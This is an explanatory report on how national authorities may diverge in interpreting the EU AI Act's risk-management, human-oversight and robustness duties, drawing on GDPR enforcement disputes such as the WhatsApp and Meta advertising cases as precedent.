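# Will national regulators interpret the EU AI Act's safety obligations differently?

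## The AI Act's safety duties and who interprets them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and the bottom level covers the many systems that face few duties or none. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. Some are part of a regulated product (Annex I), such as the software in a surgical robot. Others have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who can get a loan. Most of the duties rest on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer,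 which uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

National authorities in the 27 member states do most of the supervision of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", and postponed the high-risk duties. The national authorities therefore cannot enforce these duties yet, but some have already begun to explain them.

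### One text for 27 countries

The AI Act is a regulation, so its safety duties apply directly in every EU country. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a regulation "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (European Union, 2012, consolidated text). People and companies can rely on it before their own national courts without waiting for a national law (EUR-Lex, *European Union regulations*). A directive, by contrast, binds each country to a result but leaves it a margin for manoeuvre over form and means (EUR-Lex, *EU legal instruments*), so each of the 27 countries writes its own law. Under the AI Act, no national parliament can write its own version of the oversight duty or soften it. National law names the supervising authority and sets its procedures and the penalties.

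Morten Broberg, a law professor in Copenhagen, argues that legislation alone cannot ensure full cohesion and that coherent interpretation and application matter just as much. Consistent interpretation of the AI Act is difficult partly because it exists in 24 equally authentic language versions, and because an inspector who has spent a career on machinery will not see the same dangers in a system as a colleague from data protection. The larger reason is that the legislature deliberately used broad terms. The same articles have to cover a surgical robot and a program that scores exams, and no single error rate would make sense for both, so the legislature wrote "acceptable" or "appropriate" and left whoever applies the Act to decide what those words mean.

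### Risk management, human oversight and robustness

Article 9 concerns risk management. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must run a continuous process over the system's whole life:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse";
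3. evaluate further risks that show up in data gathered after the system is on the market;
4. adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks from step 1.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The risk that remains after these measures, both for each hazard and for the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

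Article 9 requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not say who judges or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first, and a market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks AI systems on the market) judges again if it inspects. Article 9 also does not say whether the authority should ask if the provider's judgement was reasonable or substitute its own. A provider could pass the first test and fail the second with the same file. The duty to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" raises a similar problem, because the phrase does not mention cost. One authority might demand any safeguard that engineers know how to build, while another might rely on the article's reference to "an appropriate balance" and accept less.

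The article is also slightly inconsistent about misuse. Step 4 refers only to the risks from step 1, which are those of intended use, but a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps, including those from misuse. This leaves unclear whether a provider must design against foreseeable misuse or only estimate its risks. The broader reading seems better, since Article 14 expressly covers misuse too, but the narrower one is not absurd. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic paper on this part of the law, ends by pointing to the need for further guidance.

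Article 14 concerns human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, or specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

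- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The list is fairly concrete, but the qualifier in front of it leaves room for disagreement, because a regulator can conclude that a given system needs only some of these abilities, or only a weak form of them. "Effectively" is also ambiguous, since it could describe the design (the recruiter has an override button) or the result (recruiters notice bad rankings and press it).

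One paragraph of Article 14 is an example of a closed rule. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National regulators can't interpret that number differently. However, the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Any resulting difference between countries would be one that the legislature chose to allow.

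Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means, roughly, that a system keeps working properly despite errors, faults and unexpected conditions. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must reach "an appropriate level" of all three qualities and perform consistently throughout their lives. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The two phrases set different standards, because a provider can reach an appropriate level and stop, whereas "as possible" suggests that it should keep improving resilience.

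Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. Providers declare their systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the Commission only has to "encourage", as appropriate, the development of benchmarks. The closest the Act's preamble comes to a standard is Recital 74, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page, under which the level should fit the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". That helps, but the state of the art in AI changes from month to month, so a regulator still has to decide the date at which to measure it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

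The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 15, but it made Article 15's cybersecurity requirement easier to apply. High-risk systems that meet the cybersecurity conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, now expressly count as meeting that requirement. The amendment has no equivalent provision for accuracy and robustness.

### Who interprets these words

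The Court of Justice of the European Union ranks first among the Act's interpreters. Its interpretations reach the whole Union mainly through the preliminary reference, in which a national judge who doubts what an EU rule means suspends the case and asks the Court. Broberg notes that some lawyers originally thought the answer bound only the court that had asked. But the Court's president, Lenaerts (2026), makes clear in *A Constructive Dialogue* that the answer has authority in all other cases, before the courts of any member state, in which the same rule is at stake. Any national court may refer a question, and courts of last instance must do so when a real doubt arises.

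National courts have not always followed the Court of Justice. In June 2021 Romania's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to a ruling that the Court of Justice had delivered three weeks earlier. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2022 that constitutional courts may not do this. Such clashes have concerned judicial independence and constitutional identity, and one over the robustness of CV-sorting software seems very unlikely.

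Delay is a more practical weakness. Only a "court or tribunal" can refer a question to the Court. The criteria Lenaerts lists include independence and a procedure between opposing parties. Bodies outside the judiciary sometimes meet them, as a Romanian council that hears disputes over public contracts did in 2023. A market surveillance authority probably would not, because it decides the investigations it opens. So a question about Article 9 reaches the Court only after an authority has acted, a company has challenged the decision, and a national judge has found the point doubtful. If the company complies with the order, or has no reason to challenge a lenient reading, the question does not reach the Court. References are also infrequent. Romania's courts, which Lenaerts ranks third among those of the countries that joined since 2004, made 397 from 2007 to 2025, or about 21 a year across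 all of EU law.

The Commission must issue non-binding guidelines on applying the Act, including Articles 8 to 15. On 19 May 2026, more than three months late, it published draft guidelines on the prior question of which systems are high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) stresses that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, agrees but adds that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. Both points are correct. An authority that publishes its own guidance must take the Commission's into account "as appropriate", which gives the Commission considerable influence but no veto.

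National authorities and courts rank lowest among the Act's interpreters, but they are the first to deal with an actual system, its documents and the people it has harmed. A national court can correct its country's authority, but its judgment does not bind courts in other countries. The Act also allows authorities to advise companies before a case arises. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has done this in its *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Such guidance is non-binding, like the Commission's, but a company supervised by the authority that issued it has good reason to follow it.

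### What applies now, and what the 2026 amendment changed

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication. The duties for Annex III systems had been due to start six days later. In the preamble, the EU legislature explained that both technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. It also linked timely standards and guidance to reducing "the risk of divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states. The postponement was thus partly an attempt to issue EU-level standards and guidance before national authorities had to decide cases without them.

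The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they now stand.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for countries to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement of all rules in force by then |
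| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Articles 9, 14 and 15, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for Annex I systems |

Deadlines are now sixteen months later for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. Preparations are going ahead on the assumption that the new dates will hold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessment that certain deployers must carry out from December 2027.

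A system on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt under the same condition. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Regulators in the 27 member states will also need to agree on what counts as a significant change.

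Other changes affect which systems the three articles cover. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where the articles do not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 can be set aside. The amendment also softened the AI literacy duty, reduced paperwork for smaller companies, widened the permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, and gave the Commission's AI Office oversight of some systems.

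### Two kinds of divergence

Until December 2027, no authority can order a provider to fix a breach of Article 9, 14 or 15. Interpretive divergence, in which authorities read the same legal duty differently, can for now show up only in guidance on these articles, so any example of its effects must be hypothetical. Suppose a company sells the same CV-sorting program in two countries. The first country's authority is satisfied if recruiters can override any ranking. The second country's authority wants evidence that recruiters notice bad rankings and do override them. Both rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14, and the company must run a study or redesign the program's screen for only one of the two markets.

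Enforcement already differs between countries. They had to name their AI authorities by 2 August 2025, but on 6 August 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that the transparency rules had started to apply and Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor. People in Denmark had no national authority to complain to, even though nobody disputed what the rules meant. Authorities that interpret a duty the same way can also differ in how often they inspect, how long they take or how much they fine.

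Differences in interpretation and differences in enforcement capacity need different remedies. A judgment of the Court can settle a dispute about meaning, but it doesn't give an authority more staff. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because an authority that never acts against a practice may lack staff or may think the practice is lawful without saying so.

Fragmentation exists when the same system, in the same use, satisfies Article 9, 14 or 15 in one country but breaches that article in another, and the difference lasts after the EU institutions have had a fair chance to remove it. A provider would have to change the product, or the evidence behind it, to sell it in another country. A difference between two guidance documents is not enough on its own, and differences that the Act permits, like national exceptions to the two-person check, do not count. Uneven enforcement counts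 only when it lasts so long that a duty has no practical force in a country.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, is a precedent for this problem. Like the AI Act, it has one text for every member state and uses open wording, such as the requirement that organisations protect data with "appropriate technical and organisational measures". National data protection authorities enforce it, and in cross-border cases the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead. For many of the largest American technology companies, that country is Ireland. Other authorities have repeatedly disagreed with the Irish one, and a European board has had to settle some of the disputes. Because the GDPR has applied since May 2018, there are more than eight years of evidence on how national regulators behave when they share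 a text. The two laws are more alike in how they word duties than in how they are enforced, because the AI Act takes much of its enforcement system from product safety law.

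## How the GDPR settles disputes between national regulators

Many companies that the GDPR regulates operate in every EU country. If each data protection authority acted alone, a messaging service could face 27 inquiries into one privacy notice and get 27 different answers. The GDPR tries to prevent this with the one-stop shop, a procedure in which one authority leads a cross-border case and decides it together with the other authorities concerned. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of all the data protection authorities, settles the dispute by a vote that the national authorities must follow.

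### From complaint to final decision

Under Article 56, the lead authority is the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment, which is normally the place of its central administration. People can still complain to the authority in their own country, which forwards the complaint to the lead authority and remains their point of contact. If a case concerns only a company's office in one country, or substantially affects people only there, that country's authority can usually handle it instead. If authorities disagree about which of them should lead, the EDPB decides.

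Under Article 60, the lead authority then investigates, shares what it finds, and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If none of them does, the draft binds them all and the lead authority adopts it. An objection counts only if it is "relevant and reasoned", which means it must dispute whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the planned measures comply with it, and clearly show that the draft poses significant risks to people's rights. The lead authority can revise its draft to meet the objections, and the others then have two weeks to respond. If it refuses to follow an objection, or thinks the objection is not relevant and reasoned, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.

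Article 65 governs the vote, and the EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) sets out the timetable. The EDPB has one month from the completion of the file to reach a two-thirds majority of its members. In a complex case the chair can add a second month. If there is still no decision, the EDPB has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, so a minority of just over a third can delay a decision but not block it. Each member state has one vote, including Germany, which has separate authorities for its federal states.

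The EDPB addresses its binding decision to the authorities, not to the company. The lead authority then has one month to adopt a final national decision that follows the EDPB's.

Article 66 lets countries diverge temporarily in urgent cases. An authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can skip the one-stop shop and impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it wants lasting measures, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. The EDPB adopts either one within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can also go straight to the EDPB when the competent authority has failed to act on an urgent matter. In 2023 the EDPB used an urgent binding decision to order final measures in a long dispute over Meta's behavioural advertising.

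### The WhatsApp case

The Irish authority opened an inquiry into WhatsApp on 10 December 2018. It led the case because WhatsApp's only EU establishment is in Dublin. Complaints from users and non-users, and a request from Germany's federal authority, had raised the same concern, that WhatsApp did not properly explain what it did with people's data. Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR require such explanations. Article 14 covers people whose data a company gets from someone else, and WhatsApp was getting non-users' phone numbers from its users' contact lists.

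An investigator at the Irish authority finished her report in September 2019, and a separate decision-maker took over the next month. On 24 December 2020 the authority sent its draft decision to the other regulators. It found breaches of all three articles and proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million.

Eight authorities objected: Germany's federal authority and its state authority for Baden-Württemberg, and those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. They disputed which provisions WhatsApp had breached, whether some of the data counted as personal data, and the size of the fine. The Irish authority proposed compromises on 1 April 2021. Italy withdrew one objection, but no proposal satisfied everyone, and on 3 June the Irish authority referred the dispute to the EDPB.

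The EDPB adopted its binding decision on WhatsApp on 28 July. Cyprus Mail's *Is WhatsApp compliant with privacy laws* (2021) reported that Ireland had a month to issue its "long-delayed" decision. On 2 September, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) announced a fine of €225 million, a reprimand and an order to bring the service into compliance. The binding decision also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three, according to Lewis Silkin's *Record 225 million fine imposed by DPC in WhatsApp transparency decision*. Euronews' *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225m for breaking EU data protection rules* (2021) reported the company's response that the case concerned policies from 2018.

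The case took almost 33 months, and the Irish authority spent about three quarters of that time producing its draft. The dispute procedure itself was fairly quick, taking the EDPB eight weeks from the referral.

The final fine was four and a half times the top of the Irish range, and a good part of the increase came from a disagreement over how to read Article 83(3). Under that provision, when a company breaches several provisions through the same or linked processing, the total fine "shall not exceed the amount specified for the gravest infringement". The Irish authority had calculated an amount for each of the three breaches and then imposed only the one for the gravest, Article 14. The German federal, French and Portuguese authorities read "the amount specified" as the legal maximum that the GDPR sets for the gravest type of breach, which here can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. On their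 reading, the amounts for each breach are added together, up to that ceiling.

The authorities disagreed about how to interpret Article 83(3). The Irish authority pointed out that the EDPB had no agreed position on it and that other authorities had applied it in very different ways. So three years after the GDPR took effect, the fine for several breaches could still depend on which authority led the case. The EDPB sided with the objectors, reasoning that on the Irish reading a company would pay the same for one breach as for many.

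The final fine follows that method. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, breaks it down into €90 million for breaching the general transparency principle in Article 5, €30 million each for Articles 12 and 13, and €75 million for Article 14. The EDPB had added the finding that WhatsApp breached Article 5. If the Irish authority had applied its original method to these four amounts, WhatsApp would have paid only one of them, at most €90 million.

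The objectors lost on some other points. Hungary and Italy argued that WhatsApp had broken the law intentionally. The EDPB found some evidence that the company might have known about a breach, but none that it had wanted one, and left the Irish finding of negligence in place. The EDPB dismissed Poland's objection that the fine was too low without considering its merits, because Poland had not explained what risk the draft decision posed to people's rights. Germany's federal authority also objected that the fine was too low. It calculated that the fine came to at most 11 cents for each person affected and that the Facebook group would hardly notice it, and the EDPB accepted this objection as relevant and reasoned.

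The EDPB told the Irish authority to reassess and increase the fine, but let it choose the amount. The decision settled the method of calculating fines for all national regulators.

### What the EU courts have decided

The Irish authority and WhatsApp have each gone to court against the EDPB, over different limits on its power.

The Irish authority's case arose from the Meta advertising dispute. In December 2022 the EDPB told it to investigate aspects of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that its drafts had left out, and then to write new drafts. The Irish authority sued, arguing that the EDPB can correct a draft but cannot order a new investigation. On 29 January 2025 the General Court, which hears such actions at first instance, ruled against it. According to the January 2025 case-law digest of the Court of Justice of the EU, the General Court reasoned that a binding decision must deal with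 everything in the relevant and reasoned objections. One such objection may be that a draft lacks the analysis needed to tell whether a company broke the law, and if the file contains too little information for that analysis, the EDPB must be able to ask for more investigation. The General Court added that the cooperation procedure is not "one-way", so a case can go back to an earlier stage.

The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald argues in *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* that the court inferred the EDPB's power to order further investigation from the fact that the GDPR does not rule it out. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that EU bodies have only the powers the law gives them. That is a fair criticism of the court's literal argument, but its argument from purpose seems stronger. Without that power, a lead authority could keep a question from the other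 authorities by not investigating it.

The EDPB's guidelines, as McCann FitzGerald explains, allow it to widen an investigation that began with a complaint, but not one that the lead authority opened on its own initiative, as it did in the 2018 WhatsApp inquiry. The ruling did not address this distinction. A lead authority that wants to keep control of a case's scope therefore has some reason to open the inquiry itself.

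WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the EDPB's Binding Decision 1/2021, but in December 2022 the court refused to hear the case. It held that the binding decision was an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could only challenge the final Irish decision before a national court. The Court of Justice overturned that order on 10 February 2026. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) gives two main reasons. The binding decision fixed the EDPB's position definitively, and it affected WhatsApp directly because it left the Irish authority no discretion over matters such as the finding of a breach. The case now returns to the General Court, which must decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules.

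The ruling should help uniform interpretation. A company that disputes the EDPB's reading can now challenge it directly in an EU court, whose answer will apply in every member state. Under the General Court's approach, the company would have had to sue in a national court and hope that the judge referred the question to the Court of Justice. But the ruling prolongs the uncertainty, because the merits of a decision from July 2021 were still undecided in February 2026, more than seven years after the inquiry began.

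*Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report for 2025, lists seven more company actions against binding decisions as ongoing. WhatsApp's first case, now back at the General Court, brings the total to eight.

| Company | Case | What the binding decision concerned |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | T-709/21 | Transparency (1/2021) |
| Meta | T-682/22 | Children's data on Instagram (2/2022) |
| Meta | T-129/23 | Advertising on Facebook (3/2022) |
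| Meta | T-128/23 | Advertising on Instagram (4/2022) |
| WhatsApp | T-153/23 | Use of data to improve the service (5/2022) |
| Meta | T-325/23 | Facebook data transfers out of the EU (1/2023) |
| TikTok | T-1030/23 | Children's data (2/2023) |
| Meta | T-8/24 | Advertising, under the urgent route (urgent decision 1/2023) |

Ireland was the lead authority in all eight. In two related appeals that are also pending, Meta is contesting an EDPB opinion on services that ask users either to pay or to accept advertising based on their data, and the Commission is contesting a ruling that gave a complainant the right to see the EDPB's file.

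### Why no dispute has reached a vote since 2023

The one-stop shop handles far more cases than these disputes suggest. In 2025, according to the EDPB, the authorities registered 414 cross-border cases, started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and issued 572 final decisions. They also sent each other 376 formal requests for assistance and 4,200 informal ones. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because one case can involve several procedures and many of the decisions concern cases from earlier years.

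The EDPB adopted five binding decisions in 2022, three in 2023 (one of them urgent), and none in 2024 or 2025. It sees the lack of binding decisions in 2025 as a sign of progress in building consensus, which it credits to steady dialogue between the authorities.

The earlier decisions settled questions that would otherwise have come back, and a lead authority has little reason to dispute again whether fines should be added together. The EDPB also surveyed data protection authorities about its guidance. Of the 18 that replied, most publish its guidelines unchanged, several add national guidelines based on them, and only a few rely on national versions alone. This suggests that authorities start from fairly similar guidance, although they were in effect reviewing their own joint work.

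However, the numbers are very small. Six of the eight decisions in 2022 and 2023 concerned Meta's services, so the annual count depends heavily on how many draft decisions about a few large companies the Irish authority happens to finish that year. A fall from five to zero could reflect little more than the Irish authority finishing fewer of these drafts.

A lack of disputes between regulators could reflect delay as well as agreement. While an inquiry drags on for years, other regulators have no draft decision to object to. *A missed opportunity for enforcement*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, argues that enforcement failures have let some of the most powerful companies go on violating the GDPR with little consequence. An authority may also drop an objection it still believes in, to avoid a dispute that would postpone a decision it wants.

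Authorities can also reach consensus under pressure. Since January 2025 a lead authority has known that the EDPB may require it to investigate further, which gives it a reason to concede early. This would still produce the single reading of the law that matters to a company selling the same service in 27 countries, but it would be the majority's reading rather than one the authorities had come to share. Consensus probably explains part of the change, but the absence of votes is weak evidence of how large that part is.

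### What changes in April 2027

The EU legislature has supplemented consensus between regulators with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases. Pingen (2026), in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, reports that the regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027. The GDPR sets no deadline for a draft decision, the stage that took up most of the WhatsApp case. The new regulation sets one, along with several other deadlines (Council of the EU, 2025).

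| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The authority that received a complaint forwards it to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
| The presumed lead authority confirms that it is competent | 6 weeks |
| The lead authority sends the others a summary of key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| The others comment on the summary | 4 weeks, or 6 if the lead authority extends the period |
| The lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, plus up to 12 in complex cases |
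| The lead authority adopts the final decision if nobody objects | 1 month after the objection period |
| The lead authority revises its draft or refers the dispute to the EDPB | 3 months after the objection period |
| The EDPB checks which objections qualify, before its voting period starts | 4 weeks after receiving the documents |

Simple cases, such as those that authorities can resolve by following earlier decisions, skip some of these steps and have a 12-month deadline for the draft decision. Any authority concerned can insist on the full procedure.

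In the WhatsApp case, the Irish regulator took a little over 24 months to produce its draft decision, which would break the new 15-month limit but fit within the extended one. It referred the dispute to the EDPB about six weeks later than the new rules would allow. The comparison is approximate because the 15 months run from when the lead authority confirms its competence, a step that the Regulation describes only for complaints. It is less clear when the period starts in an own-initiative inquiry like the WhatsApp one.

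The Regulation also requires authorities to try to agree on the scope of an investigation early, when they discuss the summary of key issues. If they still disagree in a complaint case, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision on the scope alone. An authority that did not comment on the scope at that stage generally cannot object to it later, unless the lead authority fails to investigate what they agreed or new evidence reveals a significant risk. These rules address the problem behind the January 2025 judgment before the investigation is finished. But the compulsory referral does not cover own-initiative inquiries, so the gap McCann FitzGerald identified remains.

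Missing a deadline has limited consequences, because a late step or decision is still valid. But a court judging whether an authority failed to handle a complaint must take the missed deadline into account, which gives complainants some leverage. Other authorities have more leverage if the lead authority extends its deadline and then misses that one too. An authority that had already warned of a need to act can then impose provisional measures in its own country, and the Regulation presumes that the matter is urgent. In that case, one regulator's delay would permit different treatment in different countries, at least for a few months.

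The new deadlines for investigations apply only to complaints lodged and inquiries opened after 2 April 2027. If the authorities use all the time they have, the first drafts under the 15-month limit will be due in about September 2028. The rules on disputes will apply sooner, to any case that a lead authority refers to the EDPB after 2 April 2027. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* points out that the new rules do not cover purely domestic cases.

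The EDPB will also have to publish yearly figures on cross-border cases, including how many the authorities open and close, how long cases last on average and how much the authorities impose in fines. The average duration will help show whether slow investigations explain the lack of disputes. The required figures do not include how many objections authorities raise or withdraw, so they will not show whether the authorities agree more often or have become more reluctant to object.

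## What Ireland and the other data protection authorities disagreed about

Most disputes the EDPB has settled by vote concerned draft decisions by the Irish authority, which leads the cases against Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft. The other authorities disagreed with it about what the GDPR means, how much it should have investigated, and how heavily it should penalise a company. The table labels these disputes "law", "scope" and "penalty", and counts bans and orders as penalties.

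| Case and date of EDPB decision | Lead authority | Type of dispute | Draft decision | What the EDPB required | Proposed and final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (July 2021) | Ireland | Law, penalty | Three breaches | A further breach, a higher fine, a shorter deadline | €30–50m; €225m |
| Facebook, advertising (December 2022) | Ireland | Law, scope, penalty | A contract can justify personalised advertising | Rejection of the contract argument, a new investigation, a higher fine | Up to about €36m; €210m |
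| Instagram, advertising (December 2022) | Ireland | Law, scope, penalty | The same | The same | €18–23m; €180m |
| WhatsApp, service improvement (December 2022) | Ireland | Law, scope | A contract can justify using data to improve the service | Rejection of the contract argument, a new investigation | Final fine €5.5m |
| Facebook, data transfers to the US (April 2023) | Ireland | Penalty | Suspension of transfers | A fine and an order covering data already transferred | None; €1.2bn |
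| Meta, advertising, urgent procedure (October 2023) | Ireland | Penalty | None | A ban across the European Economic Area | No fine |
| VRT, cookie banners (May 2026) | Belgium | Law | Dismissal of the complaint as abusive | Examination of the complaint and a new draft | No fine |

Two other decisions, 1/2020 on Twitter (another Irish case) and 1/2022 on the French hotel group Accor, dealt with objections to the size of a fine. Decision 2/2022 concerned children on Instagram. According to the EDPB's Maltese-language summary, *Deċiżjoni vinkolanti 2/2022* (2022), the service disclosed the email addresses and phone numbers of children with business accounts and made children's personal accounts public by default. A 2023 decision on TikTok followed a dispute with German and Italian regulators. The Irish Times' *Disputes among national watchdogs over Big Tech fines are no problem* (2023) reported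 that the dispute took at least a year to resolve and the final fine was €345 million.

### Whether a contract can justify personalised advertising

The Meta advertising cases are the clearest dispute over what the law means. In its final Facebook decision, the Data Protection Commission (2022) described the essential facts as "simple and not in dispute". The authorities examined the same terms of service but drew opposite conclusions from one phrase in the GDPR.

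Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Meta had relied on its users' consent for personalised advertising. Shortly before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, it rewrote the terms of service for Facebook and Instagram and switched to Article 6(1)(b), which covers processing "necessary for the performance of a contract". Users can withdraw consent, but under the new terms they had to accept the advertising or delete their accounts.

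On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, an Austrian user complained about Facebook and a Belgian user complained about Instagram. They argued that Meta was still relying on consent and was forcing people to give it. The Irish authority opened inquiries into both complaints in August 2018 and sent its Instagram draft to the other authorities on 1 April 2022. It found that Meta had not explained clearly what it did with people's data or on which legal basis, and the other authorities agreed. It rejected the complaint about forced consent because, in its view, Meta was not relying on consent.

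The EDPB's *Binding Decision 4/2022* (2022), on Instagram, sets out how the Irish authority decided whether the contract was a valid basis. The Irish authority accepted the EDPB's 2019 guidelines, which said that behavioural advertising is generally not necessary to perform a contract for an online service. But it considered the examples in guidelines helpful rather than conclusive, and it looked at this particular contract. It reasoned that because Instagram's terms described a "personalised" service that connects people with brands, any reasonable user would understand advertising to be part of the agreement. It also rejected a strict test under which processing is necessary only if the contract would be impossible to perform without it, arguing that data protection regulators should not decide what makes a contract impossible to perform.

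In the Instagram case, the authorities of Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden objected to this conclusion. Italy's authority objected on other points, including the fine. In the Facebook case, The Irish Times' *Europe’s verdict on Ireland’s Data Protection Commission is damning* listed challenges from Austria, Finland, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden.

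The objectors argued that Meta owed personalised advertising to its advertisers, not to its users, because the terms did not oblige Meta to show users personalised adverts and gave them no claim if it failed to. Austria, Spain and Sweden added that Instagram could show adverts without tracking people, for example by basing them on language or location. Several authorities also argued that because Article 21 lets people object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason, processing their data for that purpose cannot be necessary for a contract with them.

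The German and Dutch authorities questioned whether there was a valid contract, since users may not have known they were entering one. The EDPB also found the contract's validity questionable but did not base its decision on that.

Meta supported Ireland's interpretation. It argued that the EDPB could not dictate the nature of Meta's services without violating the company's freedom to conduct a business, and that the 2019 guidelines did not categorically prohibit relying on a contract for behavioural advertising. It also argued that Article 21 did not apply, because its advertising was not direct marketing. Meta submitted expert reports on the validity of its terms in ten countries.

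The EDPB sided with the objectors. It held that "necessary" has its own meaning in EU law, which regulators must interpret in light of the GDPR's aim of protecting personal data. It found that people mainly use Instagram to share content and communicate, that the advertising was useful to Meta but not objectively necessary for that service, and that less intrusive advertising was available. The EDPB also worried that the Irish reading would set a precedent allowing companies to collect almost any data by connecting it to a contract.

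The Irish reading has the advantage of starting from the terms people accepted, so regulators don't have to decide what a service is really for. The EDPB denied that it was imposing a business model, but its view of why people join Instagram comes fairly close to that kind of judgement. Still, the worry about precedent seems decisive. If a company's own terms determine what is necessary, the necessity requirement places almost no limit on the company. The Irish authority's position was also hard to reconcile with its own findings. It had concluded that users could not tell with any precision what Meta did with their data, yet it assumed that a reasonable user would expect the advertising. It answered that explaining the processing and having a legal basis for it are separate duties.

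The minutes of the EDPB's *72nd Plenary meeting* (2023) show that 25 EU members voted for each of the three decisions of December 2022, one voted against and two abstained. In *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission stressed that only ten of the 47 authorities concerned had objected on points other than transparency, and called them a "subset". The 47 apparently include Germany's state authorities, which share a single vote, so the two counts don't match exactly. Still, many authorities that had not objected must have voted for the objectors' position, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence that an authority agrees with a draft.

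The Irish authority adopted its final decisions on 31 December 2022 and gave Meta three months to comply. It fined Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. It had proposed at most €59 million for the two services together, so the total rose more than sixfold. The authority attributed the increase to the new finding that Meta had no legal basis and to the EDPB's views on the fines for poor transparency.

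Meta's obligations remained unresolved after the legal question was settled. Norway's authority asked the EDPB for urgent measures, and on 27 October 2023 the EDPB instructed the Irish authority to ban the processing across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Irish authority imposed the ban on 10 November, almost five and a half years after the original complaints. It covered behavioural advertising that relied on a contract or on "legitimate interest", another of the six legal bases (EDPB, 2023).

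### How far an investigation has to go

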